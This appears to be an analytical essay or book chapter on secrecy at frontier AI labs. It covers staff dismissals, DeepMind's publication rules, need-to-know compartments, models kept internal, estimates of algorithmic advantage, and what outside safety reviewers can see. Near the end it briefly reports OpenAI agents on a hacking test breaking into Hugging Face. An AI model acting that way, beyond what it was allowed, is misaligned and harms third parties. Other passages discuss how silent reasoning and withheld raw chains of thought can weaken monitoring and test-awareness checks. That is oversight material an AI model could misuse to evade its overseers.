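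Some safety researchers leave because their employer fires them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. A count based on public profiles would not distinguish them from people who had left for better pay.

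## Insider accounts of secrecy inside laboratories

Outsiders learn what a laboratory lets its researchers read, say and publish mainly from people who have worked there. Public profiles show when a researcher left, but not the rules she worked under. Many of these insiders have fallen out with their employer or speak anonymously, so it matters who each of them is and what they want.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

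On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and that generative AI papers the company considered strategically sensitive had to wait six months.

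ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers were never published. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One of the Financial Times' sources explained that a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities might have looked like a hostile tit-for-tat. But a person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company did not block papers about security flaws, and that it gave affected companies time to fix them before publishing.

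According to *Shifting Tides* on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This is compatible with the complaint, which was about which papers the company withheld. A few missing papers can distort the public record if their findings all favour the same side. Suppose DeepMind's researchers write ten comparisons between Gemini and a rival model, and Gemini loses five of them. If the company withholds three of those five, readers will see Gemini win five out of seven.

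An embargo makes commercial sense. In the earlier worked example, publishing a method immediately was worth $50 million, including $30 million from easier recruitment. Waiting six months would add $10 million a month, or up to $60 million, for a total of up to $110 million. Permanent concealment would earn more only if rivals needed more than 11 months to rediscover the method.

But the $30 million depends on researchers still seeing the laboratory as a good place to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that Zeki, the data company that found DeepMind's hiring advantage shrinking, says the new rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for research-minded staff. Zeki inferred this from the timing, but competitors were also offering DeepMind's researchers large sums at the time.

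"I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The remark is a guess about a hypothetical decision, although it fits the two rules. Other outlets repeated the story within days, but they did not confirm it independently because they relied on the same seven people.

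### Nicholas Carlini's departure

A month before that report, the DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini made a similar complaint under his own name. Carlini looks for ways to attack machine-learning models so that developers can make them more secure. In 2018 he joined Google Brain, which later merged into DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains why he was leaving for Anthropic after seven years.

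He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had published only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He also objected to papers that read like press releases or legal documents. Outsiders had not noticed the problem because his papers kept appearing, so a laboratory's list of publications can be a poor measure of its openness.

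Carlini's record complicates the claim that DeepMind suppressed research on rivals' weaknesses. He was the lead author of the 2024 paper in which researchers recovered one component of OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. DeepMind therefore allowed at least one such paper to be published, though Carlini does not say how hard he had to push for it.

Carlini thinks research on security and safety should be open by default, but he accepts that companies will keep private how they train the best models and design products. He thinks safety should not be a competitive advantage, because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. Bostrom made a similar distinction.

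Some people worried about AI go further and welcome silence about capabilities. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises DeepMind for avoiding hype and, the author suspected, leaving some research unpublished. This argument is compatible with Carlini's as long as a reviewer can sort papers into the two categories. That is hard with security papers, because explaining why an attack works may reveal how the model was built. A reviewer who is responsible for the company's products has a reason to call such a paper sensitive.

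Carlini left out the specifics of his complaints, which he thought the public had no compelling interest in knowing. Readers therefore cannot check which papers DeepMind delayed or why. He was also about to join Anthropic, a competitor that he believed shared his views on publication. However, he volunteered that Anthropic had given him some special treatment and that he did not know whether others would get the same assurances, which people who only want to promote a new employer rarely admit.

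### Talking about extinction

In September 2026 a former DeepMind spokesperson described limits on discussing extinction risk at the company. Unlike the publication rules, such limits would protect the company's reputation rather than keep techniques from competitors. A spokesperson probably knows more about what staff may tell journalists than about what researchers say to each other.

The public record suggests that any limits were incomplete. In 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, published their opinions on arguments that advanced AI would lead to ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* does not attribute the opinions to individuals and says they do not represent the company's views. The same year Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, co-wrote a paper claiming that AI could feasibly wipe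 out humanity. DeepMind distanced itself from the paper, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. Hutter was also an honorary professor in Australia, so the company may just have been correcting a misunderstanding about whose work it was.

Both episodes fit a rule that staff could discuss extinction in their own names but not in the company's. After May 2023 even that rule would have had a large exception, because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed it, and she discussed the subject with Fortune (2026) in August. These statements do not refute the spokesperson, because a company can let its leaders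 sign a statement and still discourage everyone else from elaborating on it.

### Need to know

Laboratories also keep secrets from their own employees. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company let people know about a compute multiplier only if they needed it for their work. As a result, he said, very few employees could leak all of Anthropic's multipliers, though more could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies work and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. Amodei had an interest in making his company sound secure, but his own staff could have contradicted his account.

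In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had similar rules, which staff called tenting. Employees working on o1 had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans for certain rooms and blocked unapproved outgoing connections. The newspaper's sources, people close to the company, said it had sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

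Some of the restrictions must be older than that, because OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. They are also a poor defence against the distillation OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of, because distillation needs no access to the office. R1 may have made OpenAI more worried about theft in general, or given its security staff an argument for changes they already wanted.

A company can also withhold a business decision from staff who might object to it. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, campaigned for months in 2026 against a deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he learned from a Signal group chat that Google had signed, because the company never announced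 the deal internally. Turner is openly partisan and resigned over the deal. But his claim that there was no announcement is more credible than his judgments about people's motives, because anyone at Google could contradict it if it were false.

### What compartments protect and what they hide

Security specialists call a group with exclusive access to a secret a compartment. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

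1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that the secret gets out within the year is 99 per cent if 500 people know it, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. Compartments also limit the damage from a single leak, because an engineer who knows one of ten methods can take only that one to a competitor.

This protection slows the laboratory's research. A hundred researchers who can all talk freely form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might discover that one of them has already solved the other's problem. If the laboratory divides them into ten closed teams of ten, only 450 of those pairs, about 9 per cent, can still talk freely.

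Safety staff need to know about many projects but build none of them, so a strict need-to-know rule can easily leave them out. If a team changes a model so that it does more of its reasoning without writing text, for example by using recurrent depth, the people who monitor chains of thought need to hear about it while the design can still change. A safety employee outside the project may not know there is anything to ask about. She may go on testing for problems that mattered in the previous model, and her managers may then cite her results as evidence that the new one is safe.

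Giving safety staff access to every compartment would increase the risk of leaks less than it may seem. In the example, adding ten of them to the 20 people who know each secret would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18 to 26 per cent. The greater problem is that each of the ten would know everything, and Amodei's system is meant to keep the number of such people very small. A laboratory could reduce this problem by telling safety staff what a method does to the model but not how to reproduce it. For example, they could learn that a model now reasons silently for longer, but not the settings that keep its training stable. Some safety questions will depend on the details, and the laboratory will then have to choose between limiting who knows them and letting safety staff examine the method fully.

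In an open letter of June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind said that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' limitations, their protective measures and the levels of risk (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). Compartmentalization can also keep such information from a company's own staff, so an employee who signs such a letter may not know what another team has found.

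### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team that Jan Leike co-led, in April 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Lock Down the Labs* as part of Situational Awareness.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on Patel's podcast that June. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithmic insights. After a serious security incident he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak involved a different document, about how to prepare for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it and sent it to three outside researchers for comments,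 which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was a reason for firing him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

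Nobody disputes that he warned about security and that OpenAI accused him of leaking, but the two sides disagree about why the company fired him instead of choosing a lighter penalty. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employer may have a valid reason to fire someone and also be glad to see him go. An outsider would have to read the document and the confidentiality rules in force at the time to judge whether it was harmless. Evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who had asked outsiders for comments would help more. If many had done so without punishment, his explanation would be much more plausible.

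Both sides had an interest in their own account of the firing. Aschenbrenner went on to write about laboratory security and to start an investment fund based on his views about AI, and both benefit if people believe he lost his job for being right about security. OpenAI wanted to avoid a reputation for punishing people who raise concerns, an accusation it also faced when it fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The much stricter secrecy that Aschenbrenner proposes would also make it harder for a safety researcher to ask outsiders for comments, as he did.

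### Models that may never leave the building

If AI systems become good at AI research, a laboratory may keep a whole model to itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously done so, and most of the rest came from universities and other companies.

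Twenty of them gave a clear answer about whether laboratories would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on things like the company or the government. The higher figure in the study's abstract, 17 out of 25, is for the broader claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

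The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in ten interviews, because chips that serve customers cannot run the laboratory's own experiments. One former employee of a frontier laboratory suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a laboratory would lose money by renting out its chips for less than ten times what they cost. The risk that capabilities would spread came up in six interviews. One PhD student expected laboratories to keep their best model hidden and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, partly because rivals could distil the best model themselves if it were released.

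The main argument against expecting secrecy was financial. A start-up founder said that people overrate the chances of secrecy, because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue. Three interviews included the argument that secrecy would fail anyway, because employees leave, spies steal and other laboratories make the same discoveries.

Later events support the six who refused to choose. In June 2026, according to Sherwood News, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but limited Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners, though its reason was fear of misuse, not a wish to keep a research advantage. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its Navier–Stokes proof.

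The study is weak as a survey. About 86 per cent of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. Ten of the 25 who did were found through recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers, which probably favoured people who already took the issue seriously. Even in a random sample of 20, if half gave a particular answer, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories, and only one person developed the list of reasons. The reasons are more useful than the percentages, because a reader can assess an argument without knowing how many people hold it.

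Interviewees who worked at frontier companies said that their employers encouraged internal conversations about AI that improves itself, and one was impressed by how openly the leaders talked about their worries. Academics were more cautious, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A laboratory can therefore be frank internally and guarded in public, which may be why current and former employees describe the same company so differently.

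### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave over secrecy have more reason to talk about it than people who are content with the rules. A laboratory where 20 researchers resent the publication process and 2,000 accept it could therefore produce the same newspaper article as one where nearly everybody resents it. Current employees sometimes speak on the record. Rohin Shah, the head of DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, gave a long interview to Wiblin in December 2025 and said he expects developers to see problems coming. He knows far more about DeepMind's current safety work than somebody who left years ago, but working there may limit what he says publicly.

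People who leave the laboratories have interests too, and these go beyond anger. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped DeepMind with its public messaging, quit in 2025 to campaign for reining in the industry. In TIME's *He Did PR for Zuckerberg, Musk, and Google*, he says of his earlier career, "I only told half the story." This unflattering admission makes him more believable, but as a former publicist he also knows how to tell an effective story. A researcher who complains about publication rules may be defending both science and her own career, since published papers help her get her next job.

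Confidentiality duties keep employees from giving the details that would let outsiders check their claims. An employee may feel free to say that getting papers approved became harder, but not to identify a paper or reviewer or give the reason. Some of DeepMind's British staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, although Google now says it will not enforce this against people who leave. When a company denies an accusation in general terms, the accuser may not be allowed to respond with details.

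Unnamed sources are the hardest to assess. Readers cannot tell whether a "former researcher" left last month or three years ago, or whether she handled publications or only heard colleagues complain. A specific claim is easier to test, even when its source is anonymous. For example, if DeepMind delays sensitive papers by six months, their results should be about six months older at publication than those in its other papers. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of the models and data that the papers use.

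## Estimates of what secrets are worth and how fast they spread

Insiders can describe how a laboratory guards its methods but rarely say how much those methods improve its models. Researchers can estimate this from outside by comparing models' test scores with the computing power used to train them. If one company's models regularly beat others of the same date and computing power, the company probably has better methods, data or engineers.

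In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected them for guessing. They estimated each model's training computation as six times its number of weights times its number of training tokens.

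### From a test score to a compute multiplier

Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(c) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score as a fraction and c is the training computation. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rise by 0.789 with ten times the computation. A model that scores 30 per cent has log-odds of −0.85, so ten times the computation would raise them to −0.06, a score of 49 per cent.

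The date effect measures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect is a company's constant advantage over small developers, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

A developer effect can be converted into a compute multiplier by asking how much extra computation would raise the score by the same amount:

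multiplier = 10^(developer effect / 0.789)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing that by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10 to the power of 0.357 is 2.3, so a small developer would need 2.3 times as much computation as DeepSeek to match its scores. The same calculation for Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a multiplier of about 60.

Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The factors overlap because the big companies also train the biggest models, so they used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders of counting the factors. Suppose computation alone explains 40 per cent of the variation, the developer's identity alone explains 25 per cent, and the two together explain 52 per cent. Computation adds 40 percentage points if counted first and 27 if counted second, an average of 33.5. The developer's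 identity adds 25 or 12, an average of 18.5, and the two averages sum to 52.

Across all 809 models, computation explained 32 per cent of the variation, and 47 per cent remained unexplained. Developer effects explained between 14 and 34 per cent, depending on which models the researchers included.

### Small advantages at the frontier

Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first year of the data, scoring 30 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last period, scoring 85 per cent with about 5,000 times the training computation. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to computation, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier.

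The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Computation alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and a better developer effect 0.3. GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size, which took away 1.3. (The figures are rounded.)

Methods mattered more for smaller models. Shared progress over the period multiplied efficiency by 7.5, and some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with company advantages and shared progress contributing about equally.

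The multiplier of 61 compares Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers, so it is weak evidence about the leading laboratories. OpenAI's estimated multiplier is about 10, but given its standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. A separate regression on 61 large models from major developers implies that OpenAI was about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but the standard errors are about as large as the difference.

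Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If a company's own models differ this much, a rival that obtains one of its methods might not match its best model.

### What a multiplier is worth in months

A laboratory can also reach a given performance by waiting until it has more chips. If its computing power grows by a factor g each year, a multiplier M is worth 12 × ln(M) / ln(g) months of waiting. At fivefold yearly growth, the shared gain of 7.5 is worth 15 months. A developer that kept its early-2023 methods would have fallen that far behind, but no company had a 15-month lead over its competitors, since they all made the gain.

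*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and very occasionally of about 10.

| Multiplier | Lead if computing power grows fivefold a year | Lead if it only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 12 months |
| 7.5 | 15 months | 35 months |
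| 10 | 17 months | 40 months |

Most single secrets therefore give a laboratory a lead of weeks, and it needs a steady supply of new secrets to stay ahead. Each lead would last longer if computing power grew more slowly, so a shortage of chips or electricity would give laboratories a stronger reason to guard their methods.

Amodei also guessed that all such improvements together were worth about a factor of four a year. The essay argues that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 per cent until its engineers restore it. Amodei might count the repair as a multiplier of 1.5, although it only gives the company the normal benefit of the chips it bought. The essay's author admits having no experience training language models, but the objection doesn't depend on such experience.

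### How firm the estimates are

Closed laboratories rarely publish the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for 16 models, including GPT-4.5. An error in these estimates changes the efficiency multiplier by the same factor. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed computation, it was ten times as efficient as the regression implies. With the same coefficients, computation would still be the main cause of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, accounting for 2.1 points.

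Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and computation accounted for 1.5 points of the rise since Llama 2. They report a total rise of 2.5 points, which seems to be a mistake, because the two models' scores imply 1.8. Computation is the largest factor whichever total is correct.

The numbers differ somewhat on another test, a set of hard mathematics problems, where shared progress accounted for a multiplier of 11 and the gap within companies widened from 41 to 186. Neither test measures performance on long programming tasks, which many customers now pay for.

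The study also leaves out ten reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included them, frontier progress depended less on computation, though computation remained the most important factor. The omission matters for progress since 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through post-training and more reinforcement learning. If so, a regression that counts only the computation used in initial training would attribute all those gains to OpenAI's secrets, even though additional computation in later stages produced some of them.

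A more basic problem is that computing power and know-how are hard to separate. A company needs special knowledge to keep a very large training run stable, so one with 5,000 times the chips but only a beginner's knowledge would probably not have produced GPT-4.5. Investors may also give a company with better methods more money for chips. The regression attributes both effects to computing power.

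### The largest known gains came from published work

One study estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less computation to train in 2023 than in 2012 for the same performance. In the later *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined which methods had made training more efficient by training small models with and without particular methods and measuring how much computation each one saved. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

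Two changes were much more valuable. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer. The second was the move from Kaplan scaling, a 2020 rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, to Chinchilla scaling, after a 2022 paper showed that researchers should use more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total multiplier of 3,360 for the period and attribute 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

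Google and DeepMind published both, so rivals could use them without poaching or copying anyone. But the study is biased towards this result because outsiders can only test methods they know about.

The value of the Transformer also depended on scale. Its multiplier over the LSTM was about 77 at the computing power typical of 2017 and about 352 at that of 2023. The second figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. If the pattern holds, a stolen method is worth more to a rival with many chips than to one with few. A method may also look unremarkable in a small experiment, so knowing that it works at full scale is valuable in itself, and a researcher can pass that knowledge on in one sentence.

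Other analysts attribute more of the progress to data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that performs about as well and costs $73. The essay guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down roughly into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Epoch AI, a research institute, also thinks that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress, and warns that some estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten under other assumptions. If data matter most, a departing employee takes less of a laboratory's advantage with her, because nobody can memorise a dataset.

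### How far open-weight models trail

The delay of open-weight models behind the best closed ones shows how long an ability stays exclusive. Three organisations measured this delay in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) combined many benchmarks into an index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model on nine benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

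| Source | Open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available on each day from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. It treated the open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated repetitions of the scores. If the open model had needed the higher central estimate, the average delay would be six months.

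The choice of tests matters more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and included some that developers could not have trained on. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores.

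It is unclear whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's rose slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones may depend on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, cheap models eventually close the gap, as long as both kinds keep gaining effective computing power. Suppose an expensive model improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy while a cheap one improves from 90 to 99. The gap in scores shrinks from nine points to less than one, but the expensive model still makes a tenth as many errors, so a customer who needs near-perfect reliability would not see the cheap model as any closer to the expensive one.

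The delay also does not measure how long a secret lasts. Laboratories keep some of their best models unreleased, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. But developers of open-weight models usually have fewer chips, which would hold them back even if they knew every secret.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training computation, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, more computation does not explain how Moonshot caught up. Moonshot may have found better methods itself or learned them from papers, recruits or rivals' outputs, but the index cannot show which.

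### Four months from o1 to R1

The spread of reasoning models can be dated more precisely. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper explaining its training. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) describes R1 as comparable to the best closed models of the time.

DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

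advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers and the reasoning that led to them more likely. This procedure needs no examples of another model's reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation. If computation grew fivefold a year, a developer without the method would have needed 17 months to make up the difference with more chips. OpenAI had the method to itself for much less time than that, at least after the launch.

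R1 was only partly a rediscovery. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, which was a valuable hint. But *DeepSeekMath* had already described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, but while copied answers could have improved R1, they would not have supplied the algorithm. Most likely, a capable team already had much of the method, and seeing o1 succeed convinced it to finish the work.

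Four months could be an underestimate of how long OpenAI's secret lasted, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the launch. The case may also be unusual. People can date it because DeepSeek succeeded quickly and published, which isn't possible for a method that nobody has rediscovered.

Once DeepSeek had published, the method spread quickly. Raschka writes that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after R1, though o1 had already given them a reason to try. Academics and other companies also improved GRPO, which they could not have done if DeepSeek had kept the algorithm secret. For example, if all eight answers to a problem are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it, so Yu and colleagues filtered out such problems. Raschka lists a dozen such changes and says developers of leading models adopted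 them.

### Whether secrecy slows progress

Secrecy makes laboratories pay for the same discovery more than once. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The research organisation METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 improvements and about $170,000. The cost of each step would probably rise as the easy ideas ran out, and a frontier laboratory also has to pay for experiments on much larger models. Using a known method can be cheap by comparison. DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its existing V3 model into R1 at $294,000, not counting salaries or earlier experiments.

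Secrecy also prevents laboratories from combining their discoveries. Suppose each of five laboratories finds a different method every year that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.2. If they keep their methods secret, each laboratory gains only that factor. If they share, the five gains multiply to 2.5 in theory. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, combined methods delivered about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce 2.5 to about 1.8. Each laboratory would still be about 1.5 times as efficient as under secrecy, a gain worth roughly three months of growth in computing power. If all five had found the same method, sharing would only have saved them from repeating the search.

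The argument against openness is that secrets help labs pay for chips. If Mertens and colleagues are right that computing power drives the frontier, a policy of openness that discouraged investment could slow progress. In the example, sharing gains a factor of 1.5 a year, but that gain would disappear if sharing also slowed the growth of computing power from a factor of five a year to 3.3.

Investment does not seem to be that fragile. Between 2023 and early 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by only about three months on Epoch AI's measure, yet the computation behind the best models in Mertens and colleagues' data grew about 5,000-fold. Investors evidently did not require a long lead. But they may have expected longer leads later, or counted on advantages that rivals could not copy, such as customers and data centres.

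On this evidence, secrecy probably slows progress somewhat, more for small developers and academics than for the frontier laboratories. Slower progress is not necessarily worse. AISI treats the delay before open-weight models catch up in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful.

None of these studies shows how much of the catching up comes from leaks. When a secret spreads, the advantage should move from one company's developer effect into shared progress. Mertens and colleagues could not observe this because they had too few models from each company to let the developer effects vary over time. With more data, a researcher could check whether a company's efficiency jumps after it hires from a particular rival, and whether similar companies that made no such hires improve just as fast. Even then, the data might miss the best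 methods if laboratories use them only in models they never release.

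## What safety reviewers can and cannot see

A laboratory that hides its methods from rivals usually hides them from outside safety reviewers too. Government institutes, research groups and academics who want to judge a model's risks depend on what its developer publishes and on any further access the developer grants them.

### What a reviewer needs

| Needed for a review | What it helps to establish | What outsiders usually get |
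|---|---|---|
| Training method | Whether training rewarded good behaviour or only the appearance of it | A few general sentences |
| Architecture | How much the model can work out without writing anything down | Little or nothing from several laboratories |
| Raw chains of thought | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it recognised a test | Summaries; a few evaluators briefly get the raw text |
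| A version without safeguards | What the model can do once somebody gets round its protections | Access for selected evaluators, or for everyone if the weights are open |
| Records of internal use | What the model does before release | Whatever the company chooses to report |

Laboratories mostly give commercial reasons for withholding the first two, and add the risk of misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

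Reviewers can easily overlook how a laboratory uses its models internally, because most safety documents accompany a release. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended as a product. A reviewer who read only the documents for released models would not have known about that model. Under its governance framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally, but assesses internal use only "in some cases".

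OpenAI has since accepted part of this argument. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes OpenAI's September statement that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside laboratories, and that transparency about specific risks and incidents is not enough.

### What laboratories publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic comparison. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, and each company could then dispute its result.

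The table gives the scores of five frontier developers. The last column shows when each published a safety document for a major model in 2025.

| Company | Score | Change from 2024 | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Claude 4: on release day |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about three weeks after the first release |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | o3: on release day; GPT-4.1: none |
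| Meta | 31 | −29 | Llama 4: on release day |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | Grok 4: about six weeks after release |

The average for all 13 companies was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. This drop exaggerates the real decline, because only nine indicators stayed the same and many of the others became stricter. The four companies new to the index also account for about half the drop, since the nine companies in both editions averaged 49. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

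The share of contacted companies that prepared a report for the index also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so Wan and colleagues searched its public documents with help from an AI agent. They may have missed something, although Anthropic had a chance to correct them.

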